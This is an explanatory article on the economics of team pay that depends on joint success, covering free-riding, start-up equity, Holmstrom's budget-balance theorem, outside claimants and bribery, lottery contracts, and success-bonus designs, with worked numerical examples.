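# Team Pay That Depends on Joint Success: Free-Riding, Gaming, Peer Evaluation and Removal

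## Team pay that depends on joint success, and why members free-ride

Team pay that depends on joint success is set by the result of the whole group's work, whatever any one member put in. Founders and early employees hold shares that make them money only if the company does well. Partners in a law firm split its profit, and a factory crew may earn a bonus in months when the plant beats its target. Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, report that the United States had 2,113 qualified profit-sharing plans in 1945 and 490,000 by 1991. The main alternative is to pay people by how they compare with their colleagues. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?*, by Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, surveys five decades of agency theory, the economics of paying people whose actions the payer cannot fully observe. It finds that which of the two works better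 depends on the organisation.

Joint pay is attractive when nobody can tell who did what. In *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz gave the standard example of two men lifting heavy cargo into trucks. Anyone can weigh the cargo they load, but the weight doesn't show how much of the lifting each man did. Economists call this team production, meaning work in which people can measure the joint output but not each member's contribution. If the two men split the day's earnings, a man who eases off avoids all of the extra effort but loses only half of what it would have earned. This gives him a reason to free-ride, which means working less than is best for the team because others share the loss.

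Alchian and Demsetz were describing work that cannot be divided into separate contributions, such as two men moving a crate that neither could move alone. Later writers use a wider definition. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes the problem as how to pay members who cannot observe one another's effort and see only the team's total output. By that definition, six people packing boxes in the same room are also a team, as long as nobody counts how many each person packs.

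### Forms of joint pay

Joint pay takes a few basic forms, compared here for a team of six whose output sells for 1.5 a unit. An equity share gives each member a fixed fraction of the output's value. With equal shares, each member earns a sixth of 1.5, or 0.25, per unit, so pay rises in a straight line from zero as output grows. A success bonus pays a member only if the whole project succeeds, so pay is zero below the target and a fixed amount once output reaches it.

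A share above a target pays nothing until output reaches a set level, then pays a fraction of the value of everything beyond it. Gainsharing is a common version. Nalbantian and Schotter describe it as letting employees keep part, usually 50 to 75 percent, of any improvement on the group's own past performance.

| Joint output (units) | Equity share of one sixth | Bonus of 112.5 for reaching 450 | One sixth of revenue from units above 300 |
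|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 18.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 300 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| 449 | 112.25 | 0 | 37.25 |
| 450 | 112.5 | 112.5 | 37.5 |
| 600 | 150 | 112.5 | 75 |

Effort depends on the slope, the amount that one more unit of output adds to a member's pay. The slope is 0.25 at every level of output under the equity share. Under the bonus, it is zero except at the 450th unit, which adds 112.5 to each member's pay. Real contracts often combine these schemes. In one that Nalbantian and Schotter study, members split all the revenue if it reaches a target and get a low fixed wage if it falls short.

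### Start-up equity

Employees' equity in a start-up mostly pays like a share above a target, even though it looks like an equity share. Three features of the usual contracts cause this.

Many employees hold stock options instead of shares. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, define a stock option as the right, but not the obligation, to buy company shares at an agreed "strike price" after a vesting period. If the shares are worth less than the strike price, the option is not worth using.

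Vesting means earning ownership of granted equity over time. An employee who leaves early loses the unvested part and may also lose vested options. According to Kiplinger's *Employee Stock Options*, most options run for ten years from the grant, but a departing employee typically has only 90 days to buy the shares.

The third feature is the liquidation preference, investors' right to take a set amount out of a sale before anyone else. Sanga and Talley (2023) explain in *Don't Go Chasing Waterfalls* that founders and early employees typically hold common stock while venture investors hold preferred stock, and that the investors' preference works like a debt the company must repay first. Carta, a company that manages share records for start-ups, gives an example in which investors put in $1 million for half of the shares and common stockholders own the other half. If the company sells for $1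 million, the common stockholders get nothing. If it sells for $2 million, they get $1 million. At $3 million, the investors do better by converting their stock to common, and each side gets $1.5 million. Common stockholders therefore receive none of the first million, all of the second and half of anything above that.

Some investors negotiate a preference of twice their money, in which case a sale at $2 million would also leave common stockholders with nothing. The law firm Fenwick's *Venture Beacon Q1 2026* (2026) found that such terms were still rare in early 2026. But the ordinary preference is enough to leave employees with nothing in a middling sale. When investors pushed through the sale of the software company Trados for $60 million, they received $52 million, managers received an $8 million bonus for completing the deal, and common stockholders received nothing.

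Walker (2025), in *Founders Will Get Back 50 Percent of Employee Options*, reports from Carta's records that people who left their companies in 2025 gave up more than 70 percent of their vested options. Walker's explanations include doubts about the company's future, but also employees who lacked the cash to buy the shares or did not know they had to, so the figure does not measure how much start-up equity is worthless.

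### A worked example with six members

The numbers in this example come from a laboratory experiment by Nalbantian and Schotter. Each of six members chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 100, at a personal cost of *e*²/100. Each unit of effort produces one unit of output, which sells for 1.5. The experiment also added a random shock to output of up to 40 units in either direction. The shock averages zero, so it does not change anyone's expected payoff when members split the revenue, and the calculations can leave it out.

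Efficient effort is the level that maximises output minus everyone's cost of effort. One more unit of effort brings in 1.5 and costs the member 2*e*/100, which rises as the member works harder. Effort should go up until the two are equal:

1.5 = 2*e*/100, so *e* = 75.

When six members each contribute 75, they produce 450 units, worth 675. Each member receives 112.5 and bears a cost of 75²/100 = 56.25, leaving a payoff of 56.25.

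Now let the members split the revenue equally and choose their effort for themselves. The cost of an extra unit is the same as before, but the member who supplies it gets only a sixth of the 1.5:

1.5/6 = 0.25 = 2*e*/100, so *e* = 12.5.

Output falls to 75 units, worth 112.5. Each member receives 18.75, bears a cost of about 1.56, and ends up with about 17.2, less than a third of what each could have had.

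That second calculation does not depend on the other members' effort. If the other five work at 75, a member who also works at 75 gets 56.25, and one who drops to 12.5 gets 95.31. If the other five work at 12.5, a member who works at 75 loses 21.88, and one who also works at 12.5 gets 17.19. Either way, the gain from dropping to 12.5 is 39.06. Working at 12.5 is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is best for a member whatever the others do. All six working at 12.5 is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no member gains by changing only their own. All six working at 75 is not an equilibrium, because each of them could gain by working less. This is a six-player prisoner's dilemma, because each member's best individual choice leaves everyone with 17.19 instead of the 56.25 they would get if all six worked at 75.

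Free-riding does more damage in larger teams. When *n* members share equally, each receives 1.5/*n* for every extra unit of effort they put in, so each chooses an effort of 75/*n*. The efficient effort remains 75 and the efficient payoff 56.25 for any team size.

| Members | Effort each | Team output | Efficient team output | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 56.25 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 75 | 150 | 42.19 |
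| 6 | 12.5 | 75 | 450 | 17.19 |
| 20 | 3.75 | 75 | 1,500 | 5.48 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 75 | 7,500 | 1.12 |

If the cost of effort is quadratic, a hundred people sharing output equally produce exactly what one person would produce alone. With other cost curves, total output could rise or fall somewhat as the team grows. Each member's effort still falls as long as each further unit of effort costs more than the last and a larger team means a smaller share. Nalbantian and Schotter compare joint output to a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they paid for it, but they note that each person's share of a fixed output shrinks as more people divide it.

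Paying members a share only of revenue above a target can make free-riding worse. Suppose the six members split only the revenue from units beyond the 300th. An extra unit is then worth at most 0.25 to the member who supplies it, so nobody ever gains by supplying more than 12.5 units. Together, the six would supply at most 75, far short of 300. Members who work this out expect no pay and supply nothing. The problem also arises with unequal shares. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, traced it to the balanced budget, the rule that the members together receive exactly the whole output.

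### Free-riding and failed coordination

In the equal-sharing team, a member shirks even when certain that the other five will work. People can also shirk because they expect the others to, even though they would gladly work if they expected the others to work. This coordination failure can arise when efforts are complementary, meaning that each is worth more when others also work, as with the crate too heavy for one man. Efforts are substitutable when each is worth less the more others work. If several engineers are hunting for the same fault, for example, each one's work is worth less the harder the others look, since only one of them needs to find it. The six-member example falls between the two, because a unit of effort adds one unit of output no matter what anyone else does.

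Suppose instead that output is six times the *lowest* effort in the team, as when a convoy moves at the speed of its slowest truck, and that members still share it equally. Each member now receives 1.5 times the lowest effort and bears the cost of their own effort. If everyone is at 50, a member who goes higher incurs more cost and adds nothing to output, while a member who goes one unit lower loses 1.5 and saves only about 1. No one gains by changing their effort, so everyone at 50 is a Nash equilibrium, as is every other common level from 0 to 75. The temptation to free-ride has gone, since a member who drags down the lowest effort loses as much revenue as each of the others. But the team can still get stuck at 20, with a payoff of 26 each, if members expect that level from one another.

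A success bonus can create the same difficulty even where output is a plain sum of efforts. Suppose each member of the original team, without the random shock, gets 112.5 if output reaches 450 and nothing otherwise. If the other five choose 75, the sixth nets 56.25 by matching them and at most zero by doing less, so everyone choosing 75 is an equilibrium, unlike under equal sharing. Everyone choosing zero is also an equilibrium, because one member cannot reach 450 alone even at full effort.

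The bonus does not rule out free-riding either. If four members put in full effort of 100 each, one puts in 50 and one puts in nothing, the total is 450, and none of them would gain by changing their own effort. The member who puts in nothing collects 112.5, while the four at full effort keep 12.5 each.

Free-riding and failed coordination can look identical from outside, since both show up as low output. They differ in how a member would act if sure that everyone else was going to work. Under equal sharing, a member who believed the other five's promise to work would still do best by choosing 12.5, whereas under the bonus the same promise can be enough to get the whole team working.

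Suppose each of the other members will either work at 75 or do nothing. One idle member is enough to sink the project, because no single member can make up the missing 75 units by going from 75 to 100. Working costs a member 56.25 and earns 112.5 if all the others work, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all work is above one half. If five colleagues decide independently, each must be at least 87 percent likely to work. In a team of twenty with the same bonus and a target of 1,500, the figure is 96 percent.

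## Theory: why dividing all of the output cannot produce efficient effort

Under equal sharing, each of the six members puts in 12.5 units of effort, when 75 would be best. Holmstrom proved that no rule can make efficient effort an equilibrium as long as the members always divide exactly what they produce. This condition rules out cutting everyone's pay sharply as soon as output slips, because the members must still divide all the remaining output.

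### The theorem and its proof

Border sets out the assumptions. The team has at least two members, and its output does not depend on chance. Extra effort by any member adds to output, though never more than that member's previous unit of effort did. Each member's payoff is pay minus a cost of effort, and each further unit of effort costs at least as much as the last. Output and cost both change smoothly with effort. Members are indifferent to risk, so they value a one-in-six chance of 600 at 100. At the efficient level of effort, every member exerts some effort, and the surplus (output minus everyone's cost of effort) is positive.

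Nobody sees anyone else's effort, so pay can depend only on the value of total output, *x*. Member *i* receives *s*ᵢ(*x*), and with a balanced budget these amounts add up to *x* at every level of output. No such rule makes efficient effort by everyone a Nash equilibrium, even if it fines some members to pay others or makes pay jump when output reaches a target.

For rules without jumps the proof takes a few lines. Write *x*ᵢ′ for the value that a little more effort from member *i* adds to output, *v*ᵢ′ for what that effort costs the member, and *s*ᵢ′ for the fraction of each extra unit of money that goes to the member. Efficient effort requires

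*x*ᵢ′ = *v*ᵢ′.

A member who looks only to their own payoff stops at the point where

*s*ᵢ′ × *x*ᵢ′ = *v*ᵢ′.

Both can hold only if *s*ᵢ′ = 1, so each member's pay must rise one for one with output. But the members' fractions of an extra unit of money have to sum to one, and here they would sum to *n*. In the six-member team, one more unit of output brings in 1.5, so each member would have to receive 1.5 for it, for a total of 9.

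Border labels this a "fake proof" because it leaves out pay rules with jumps, which a team might try. The full argument starts with all six members at 75 and has one ease off to 74. That saves the member 1.49 in effort and costs the team 1.50 in revenue. To deter it, the member's pay must be at least 1.49 lower at 449 units than at 450. Output is 449 whichever member eases off, so the pay of all six must fall by at least 1.49 each, or 6 × 1.49 = 8.94 in total. Under a balanced budget, total pay falls by exactly as much as revenue, which is 1.50. At least one member therefore loses less than 1.49 in pay and gains by easing off.

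The same calculation applies to any team that meets the assumptions. At efficient effort, a member who works slightly less and lowers output by ε avoids effort worth almost exactly ε to them. Deterring all *n* members therefore requires their pay to fall by about *n*ε in total, but total pay falls by only ε because the team divides all of its output. Border completes the proof by letting ε shrink to zero.

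This arithmetic also limits output in the worked example. A member at effort *e* saves about *e*/75 by cutting effort enough to lower revenue by 1. The six members' savings cannot sum to more than 1, so their efforts cannot sum to more than 75. Equal sharing already delivers 75 units, so no balanced rule can do better in an equilibrium where all six do some work and each chooses a single level of effort.

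Legros and Matthews (1993) worked out exactly when a balanced rule can succeed, and Miller (1997) restates their condition in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*. It concerns what each member would save by single-handedly lowering output from the efficient level to a given lower level. A balanced rule can work only if, for every such lower level, the members' savings add up to no more than the fall in output.

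Teams with smooth production fail this test, but some others pass. In a convoy that moves at the speed of its slowest truck, a driver who slows from 75 to 74 costs the team 9 in revenue. That is more than the 8.94 that six drivers would save at 1.49 each, so equal shares can sustain efficient effort. Most teams whose members choose among a few distinct effort levels also pass. If output falls by 100 when one member idles and by 120 when another does, the size of the shortfall shows who idled, and the others can keep that member's pay.

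### The group penalty

Holmstrom's remedy is to give up the balanced budget and penalise the whole group for a shortfall. The success bonus of 112.5 each for reaching 450 does this. The six still receive the whole 675 if they reach the target, but their total pay drops by 675 if they miss it by one unit. That drop is far more than the 8.94 needed, so everyone working at 75 becomes an equilibrium.

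The bonuses need not use up the output. Border's version works with any bonuses that exceed each member's cost of effort and total less than the output. Here, bonuses of 60 each would be enough, leaving 315 for someone else.

The group penalty makes efficient effort possible, but the team can still end up in an equilibrium where no one works. Removing that equilibrium requires a different bonus design.

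Random shocks can make the penalty expensive. With the experiment's shocks of up to 40 units either way, Nalbantian and Schotter calculate that effort of 75 is an equilibrium if members split all the revenue when output is at least 450 units and each get a wage of 1.125 when it is lower. But a team working at 75 still misses the target about half the time, so each member's pay averages about 60. After an effort cost of 56.25, each keeps less than 4, compared with 17.19 from free-riding under equal sharing. Almost half of the revenue, about 315 out of 675, goes to whoever collects the forfeits.

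A lower target avoids that waste if the team knows how far bad luck can reduce output. When every member supplies 75 units of effort, output never falls below 410. Suppose each member gets 112.5 if output reaches 410 and pays a fine of 10 if it doesn't. A member who withholds one unit of effort saves 1.49 but raises the chance of a miss by a little over one percentage point. Since a miss costs the member 122.5, the expected loss is slightly more than the saving. Everyone supplying 75 is again an equilibrium, and this time nobody ever pays the fine. Someone outside the team has to bear the risk, because they receive between 615 and 735 but always pay out 675. If the shocks have no known limit, a hard-working team will sometimes miss the target through bad luck and lose its pay.

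### Who keeps the forfeited money

Suppose the team produces 449 units, worth 673.5. The contract gives the members nothing, but the goods still exist. All six would rather cancel the contract and take 112.25 each, as *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) points out. Members who foresee this won't believe the penalty will be enforced. They expect to share whatever they produce, so each goes back to 12.5.

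The threat becomes believable when an outside claimant has a contractual right to the money that members forfeit. After a near miss, the claimant is owed 673.5 and has no reason to waive it. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the owner of a firm. In Alchian and Demsetz's account, the owner monitors the workers and receives the firm's profit as the reward for monitoring well. Holmstrom's owner doesn't need to monitor them and only has to be ready to collect what they forfeit. Holmstrom concluded that firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers have an advantage over partnerships that divide all of their output among the people who produce it.

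The claimant cannot be someone whose effort the team relies on, because a worker who also collected the forfeits would profit by causing a shortfall. But a member who stops producing can be the claimant. If the other five members of a team of six each work at 75, they make 375 units, worth 562.5. Under the contract, each of the five receives 103.125 for reaching 375, and the idle sixth receives a fixed 46.875. If the five fall short, the sixth receives the entire output. If they exceed 375, they split the extra among themselves. At 375, every member nets 46.875, which is less than the ideal 56.25 but nearly three times what equal sharing gives them. The budget balances, and the theorem still holds, because efficient effort would require the sixth member to work too. Legros (1989) drew a similar lesson from his analysis of partnerships, which he thought explained why partners might choose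 a manager among themselves and rotate the job.

Holmstrom also suggested that members post bonds in advance and that each then receive the full value of the team's output. Each member's pay would rise one for one with output, as the proof requires. For the six to end up with 112.5 each, however, every member would have to post 562.5 before work began, which is ten times what the effort costs them and more than most people can afford. Legros objected that the proposal does not specify who pays, or what happens to the bonds, if output falls short. It also needs an outside party, because six full payments of 675 total much more than the team earns.

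### The claimant's interest in failure

If the penalty works without supervision, it ought to be cheaper than paying supervisors, yet firms spend heavily on supervision. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984) offered an explanation in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*. The outside claimant makes far more money when the team fails, and can cause a failure by secretly paying one member to shirk. Uno's Japanese-language review, *階層組織の失敗* (鵜野, 2024), discusses their argument and the replies to it.

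In the six-member team, the claimant gets nothing when output reaches 450, because the members take the whole 675. The claimant therefore offers one member a bribe of 113 to work at 74 instead of 75. That member nets 113 − 54.76 = 58.24, slightly more than the 56.25 from honest work. Output falls to 449 units, and the claimant receives the full 673.5 and keeps 560.5 after paying the bribe. The other five have each put in 56.25 of effort for no pay. If they suspect such a deal, they have no reason to work.

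Giving the claimant a stake in success does not help much. Suppose each member's bonus is *b* and the claimant keeps the rest. The claimant then keeps 675 − 6*b* if the team succeeds, and 673.5 − *b* if it fails because the claimant paid a bribe of *b*. The claimant earns more from success only if *b* is 0.30 or less, and nobody will do work that costs them 56.25 for a bonus of 0.30. Hiring a second outsider to collect what the first one forfeits does not solve the problem, since the second could bribe people as well.

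Gaynor (1989), in *The Presence of Moral Hazard in Budget Breaking*, argued that members can keep the claimant honest. If they can see total output and luck plays no part in it, any shortfall proves that someone cheated, and they can then dismiss the claimant and give the forfeited money to charity. He added that competition would discipline claimants even when members cannot detect the bribe immediately. Because the job takes no effort, others would do it for almost nothing, and a claimant who made a profit would soon lose it to a cheaper rival. Third, he proposed a fixed fee, since a claimant who receives 15 whatever the output gains nothing from a shortfall.

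Hammond and Miller (1992), in *Moral Hazard in Work Organizations*, thought that little of this would work in a real firm. Workers generally cannot fire the owner. If they could, they could also take back the forfeited money, so the penalty would not be credible. When luck affects output, a shortfall no longer proves that anyone shirked, because a machine may have worn out or someone may have sabotaged it.

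Workers may not know whether they reached the target. In 1988 the chemical company Du Pont tied part of the pay in its fibres division to profit, with no bonus below 80 percent of the target. A union representative at its nylon plant in Delaware asked how workers would know whether they had met it, when management could wipe out a year's profit by writing down assets.

Hammond and Miller also considered paying the claimant a fixed fee and sending the forfeits elsewhere, such as to a charity. The charity would then have the same reason to bribe a worker as the claimant had, and the claimant would have little reason to check the output carefully. Hammond and Miller did not expect the threat of dismissal to work for long either. A claimant in the last year before retirement has nothing to lose by cheating, so members who foresee this will dismiss the claimant a year earlier. That year then becomes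 the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year, back to the first.

That last objection depends on a known final date and on people who reason all the way back from it, so it is weaker in a business with no planned end. Also, no court would enforce the bribe, so the member who shirks has to trust the claimant to pay. But the other objections apply to most large firms. Gaynor's remedies suit a small team that hires its own claimant and can count its own output. Where the claimant also runs the business, a write-down may achieve the same result without a bribe.

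### Lotteries for members who dislike risk

Rasmusen kept the budget balanced by dropping the theorem's assumption that members are indifferent to risk. Under his "massacre" contract, the six split the revenue equally if output reaches 450. If output falls short, a lottery picks one member to receive all the revenue, and the other five get nothing. Members with savings can stake those too, so that each loser pays the winner a fine.

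In the version without fines, if one member idles while the others work at 75, output is 375 units, worth 562.5, and the idler has a one-in-six chance of getting all of it. That chance is worth 93.75 on average, more than the 56.25 from working, so a member who is indifferent to risk would idle. A member who prefers a certain 56.25 to a one-in-six chance of 562.5 would not.

Rasmusen compared this with a "scapegoat" contract, in which the lottery picks one member to get nothing and the other five share the output. A shirker has a five-in-six chance of receiving 112.5. The average is again 93.75, but the risk is much lower, so the contract deters only people who strongly dislike risk. For a given average, no balanced contract can expose a shirker to more risk than the massacre contract does. Rasmusen used this to prove that, among identical members, the massacre contract can achieve efficient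 effort whenever any balanced contract can.

The contract requires no information beyond total output, but members must either dislike risk enough or have enough wealth to lose. Rasmusen showed that either condition is sufficient. No outsider gains if the team fails. Members might still renegotiate after learning that output is low but before the draw, when they would all rather share equally. Rasmusen's solution is to hold the draw after the work is done but before anyone knows the output. If all the members have worked, they lose nothing by drawing early, and the winner will then block any attempt to change the terms.

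His model assumes that luck does not affect output, which he called a major weakness. If a team's output sometimes fell short despite full effort, five honest people would lose all their pay each time.

### A member who occasionally idles

Legros and Matthews showed that a team can come very close to efficiency with a balanced budget, even when members are indifferent to risk and production is smooth. One member occasionally shirks on purpose, and the others do not know when. If another member shirks at the same time, the combined shortfall proves that someone else shirked too, although that member's shirking would normally go unpunished.

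Two members with the costs and prices of the worked example can do it as follows. Efficient effort is 75 each, for 150 units worth 225. The first member works at 75 most of the time and occasionally does nothing. The second is always supposed to work at 75, so output should never drop below 75. If it does, the second member must have shirked.

- If output is *Q* units and *Q* is at least 75, the first member receives (*Q* − 75)²/100 and the second receives the rest of the revenue.
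- If *Q* is below 75, the first member receives all of the revenue plus a fine from the second.

As long as the second member works at 75, the first member's pay exactly matches the cost of whatever effort the first chooses, so the first is equally willing to work or idle. A fixed payment from the second to the first can divide the surplus between them without changing anyone's incentives. The second would like to ease off to about half effort, and usually nobody could tell, so the fine has to be large enough to make up for how rarely the first member idles.

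| How often the first member idles | Smallest fine that keeps the second at 75 | Average surplus lost, out of 112.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 184 | 5.63 |
| 5% | 464 | 2.81 |
| 1% | 2,714 | 0.56 |
| 0.1% | 28,027 | 0.06 |

Coming within half a percent of the full surplus requires a fine of 2,714, twelve times the value of everything the pair produces. Nobody pays the fine as long as both members play their parts, but the threat works only if the second member could pay it. Legros and Matthews found that the liability members can bear is the only limit on how close they can get to efficiency.

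The scheme also depends on strong assumptions about what members believe. The first member has no positive reason to idle one time in a hundred instead of never, yet the second has to expect exactly that frequency. Legros, who had an early version of the result in his thesis, suggested that such beliefs might come from past experience, knowing one's partners in other settings or talking beforehand, but he did not try to explain them further.

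Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, derived the exact condition under which a balanced rule can sustain efficient effort in teams whose output depends partly on luck. When members can lose only limited amounts, the condition depends on the average amount they can lose, however unevenly it is spread, so one wealthy partner can make up for several who have little.

### Measuring more than one output

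Large fines are unnecessary if the team can measure its work in more than one way. Battaglini (2006), in *Joint production in teams*, considered teams that produce several measurable outputs, such as the number of boxes packed and the number damaged. Let *m* be the number of outputs and *n* the number of members, and let *a*ᵢ be the number of separate efforts that member *i* chooses, such as speed and care. A balanced rule that limits what each member can lose can almost always achieve efficiency if

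(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ)/(*n* − 1) < *m*,

and generally cannot otherwise. For six members who each choose one level of effort, the left side is 6/5, so two outputs are enough. If each of the six chooses both speed and care, it is 12/5 and they need three. Two members who each choose one effort also need three, because the left side is exactly 2.

The condition comes from counting the members who could have caused a bad result. With a single output, any member could have caused a small shortfall, so a rule that deters them all has to punish them all, and nobody is left to receive the money. With two outputs, each member's shirking usually produces its own combination of results. One member's shirking may lead to fewer boxes, while another's leads to slightly fewer boxes and many more damaged ones. When the inequality holds, for almost any result that one person's shirking could cause, there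 is at least one other member who could not have caused it. The rule can pay the forfeited money to that member, who takes the place of the outside claimant.

Battaglini's rule works even if members have little wealth, but it depends on measurements good enough to tell one person's shirking from another's. Identical jobs are therefore an exception to the "almost always" in his result. If six people do the same job, shirking by any of them affects output in the same way, so a second measure of their joint output would not show who shirked. Information about individuals can work where more measures of the whole team do not. Miller proved that a team of three or more can achieve efficient effort if one member sees what one colleague does and reports on it.

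## Theory: success bonuses that make work the best choice whatever others do

A group penalty leaves in place an equilibrium in which nobody works. To remove that equilibrium, an employer has to offer terms under which members will work even if they start out doubting that the others will. Economists have found several ways to do this, and they differ greatly in what they cost the employer.

Their models use a simpler team than the one in the worked example. Each member either works or shirks, the project either succeeds or fails, and the employer sees only the result. Members have no money to pay fines, so the employer has to motivate them with a success bonus alone.

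### The condition for dominance

Suppose that work costs member *i* an amount *c*ᵢ. Write *P*(*J*) for the chance of success when the members of some group *J* work and everyone else shirks. If *J* is the group of colleagues who are working, member *i* can raise the chance of success by *P*(*J* + *i*) − *P*(*J*), which is worth the bonus multiplied by that rise. Work is a dominant strategy when the bonus *b*ᵢ satisfies

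*b*ᵢ > *c*ᵢ / *m*ᵢ,

where *m*ᵢ is the smallest such rise over every group of colleagues who might be working, from none of them to all of them. If work costs 200 and always adds at least ten percentage points to the chance of success, any bonus above 2,000 makes it dominant.

The smallest rise in the chance of success need not occur when everyone else shirks. *Unique Implementation in Team Production* (Wu, 2024) gives an example with three interchangeable workers whose effort costs ½ each. One person working alone succeeds half the time. A second adds only 1/6, because two people who disagree get stuck, and a third adds 1/3 by breaking ties. A worker's effort therefore adds least when exactly one colleague works, so the dominance bonus is ½ ÷ 1/6 = 3. An employer who considered only the case where nobody else works would offer 1, which is too little.

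Some projects have no dominance bonus. In the six-member team with a target of 450 units, one member working alone always falls short, so the smallest rise in the chance of success is zero. No bonus is therefore large enough to make work the best choice when nobody else works.

### Three prices for a team of two

The standard example comes from a 2004 paper by the economist Eyal Winter. In his lecture slides on that paper, *Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2024), each team member has one task. A member who works always completes the task, while one who shirks completes it with probability *p*. The project succeeds only if every task is complete, so each shirker multiplies the chance of success by *p*.

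In a team of two with *p* = 1/3 and an effort cost of 200 each, the project is certain to succeed if both members work, has a 1/3 chance if one works, and has a 1/9 chance if neither does. If a member's colleague works, the member's own effort raises the chance of success from 1/3 to 1, so a bonus of 200 ÷ 2/3 = 300 covers the effort. If the colleague shirks, that effort raises the chance only from 1/9 to 1/3, so the bonus must be 200 ÷ 2/9 = 900. At exactly these amounts members are indifferent between working and shirking, so the employer has to add a little to each.

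With bonuses of 300 each, or 600 in total, both working is an equilibrium, but so is both shirking. If one member shirks, the other expects 300/3 − 200 = −100 from working and 33 from shirking.

Paying one member 900 and the other 300, a total of 1,200, removes the bad equilibrium. The first member works whatever the second does, and the second, knowing this, works too. Economists use the term "unique implementation" for designing pay so that the only equilibrium is for everyone to work.

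To make work each member's best choice whatever the other does, the employer must promise each a success bonus of 900, or 1,800 in total. The project always succeeds when both work, so the employer pays the full 1,800 for effort that costs the members 400 between them.

### How the price grows with the team

With *n* members, the worst case is that all the others shirk. One person's work then raises the chance of success from *p*ⁿ to *p*ⁿ⁻¹, and the dominance bonus is

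*c* / [*p*ⁿ⁻¹(1 − *p*)].

For *p* = 1/3 and *c* = 200, the bonus is 2,700 per member in a team of three and about 5.9 million per member in a team of ten. The bonuses for the team of ten total 59 million, for work that costs the team 2,000. If success is worth less than 59 million to the employer, the employer would rather the project failed, which brings back the claimant's interest in failure.

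The bonus needed to make work the best choice whatever others do grows so sharply because the members' efforts strongly complement each other. If each shirker multiplies the chance of success by 1/3 and nine of ten people shirk, the project will almost certainly fail even if the tenth works. If each shirker instead multiplies the chance by 0.9, the bonus is 5,162 for each of the ten members, compared with 2,000 to make joint work one equilibrium among others. If each member's work adds exactly ten percentage points to the chance of success whatever the others do, both bonuses are 2,000.

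An employer who can measure the results of smaller groups can also avoid most of the cost. Five pairs, each with its own project and success bonus, would need 900 per person, or 9,000 in all. Competition between teams is another way to make working the best choice whatever others do, and an employer who has signals of individual effort can pay smaller bonuses.

### Why identical members get unequal pay

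Winter looked for the cheapest public bonuses that leave everyone working as the only equilibrium. With three members, everyone shirking is an equilibrium unless somebody's bonus exceeds 2,700, so one member must get more than that. To rule out an equilibrium in which only that person works, a second member must get more than 900. The third can count on both of the others to work and needs only 300. The total is 3,900, compared with 8,100 for making work dominant for all three.

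Equal public pay would eliminate this saving. Someone must receive 2,700 to break the equilibrium in which nobody works, so equal pay would mean 2,700 for everyone. Winter proved that the cheapest public scheme gives every member a different bonus if and only if each additional worker raises the chance of success by more than the one before.

Tiny differences in effort cost can lead to large differences in bonuses. In one of Winter's examples, *p* is ½ and three members have effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest scheme pays them 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004 respectively, so the member with the lowest cost receives almost four times as much as the member with the highest. Goerg, Kube and Zultan (2010) later tested unequal bonuses of this kind in the laboratory.

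The cost is high only if members choose separately and at the same time. Winter found that the lowest bonus, 300 each, is enough if members can switch together from shirking to working whenever all of them would gain. If two members both shirk, each expects 33, so both would gain by switching together to working, which gives them 100 each.

Working in sequence also lowers the total bonus needed if the second member can see whether the first has worked. With a bonus of 300, the second member works if the first did, but not otherwise. The team is therefore certain to succeed if the first member works and has a one-in-nine chance if not, so the first needs a bonus of only 200 ÷ 8/9 = 225, for a total of 525. If one person can do both tasks, a single bonus of 450 is enough, because that person doesn't have to rely on anyone else to work.

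### Private offers

Winter's scheme assumes that members know one another's bonuses. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) showed that an employer can pay less, and pay members equally, by making the offers private.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether the first member gets 900 or 300. The second member knows about the coin but does not see how it lands. If the first member gets 900, he or she certainly works. The second member therefore knows there is at least an even chance that the first is working, so the second's own work raises the chance of success by at least (2/3 + 2/9)/2 = 4/9. A bonus of 200 ÷ (4/9) = 450 is enough to make the second member work. Since the second member will work, the first will work even for 300. The second member's bonus is 150 higher than in Winter's scheme, but the first member's is 300 lower on average, so the expected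 total is 1,050.

The employer can save more by making both members uncertain:

1. The employer secretly draws a number from 1 to 100 and tosses a coin to pick one member.
2. That member receives the number drawn, and the other receives the next number up. Neither learns the other's number.
3. Number 1 comes with a bonus of 900, number 101 with a bonus of 300, and every number in between with 450.

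Whoever holds number 1 works whatever the colleague does. The holder of number 2 knows that the colleague is equally likely to hold 1 or 3, and so has at least an even chance of a working colleague, which makes a bonus of 450 enough. The holder of number 3 can now count on a colleague with number 2 to work, and the same reasoning applies to each number up to 101. The expected total is 900 + 300/100 = 903, and both members receive 450 in 99 draws out of 100. Drawing from a longer list of numbers brings the total as close to 900 as the employer likes. Halac and colleagues proved that if members know their own bonuses but cannot see one another's effort, no scheme can guarantee that both work for an expected total below 900.

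Savings are far larger in bigger teams. Members who think they are equally likely to hold any place in the order each need a bonus of *cn*/(1 − *p*ⁿ). For ten members, the bonus is about 2,000 each, or 20,000 in total, compared with almost 8.9 million in total under Winter's public scheme.

Private offers also remove the odd effect of small differences in effort cost. If one member's effort costs 200 and the other's costs 288, the best private bonuses are 495 and 594, so the member with the higher cost gets more. Under public offers, the cheapest scheme pays the first member 900 and the second 432.

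All of this depends on members not comparing offers. If two members show each other their offers of 450, they learn that neither has the 900 that would make working the best choice whatever the other does. Both shirking is then an equilibrium again, because if one shirks, the other expects 450/3 − 200 = −50 from working and 50 from shirking. Halac and colleagues also describe an equilibrium in which everyone discloses their terms, because the other members assume the worst about anyone who doesn't. If members can prove what their offers are, the employer can no longer count on paying less than under Winter's scheme.

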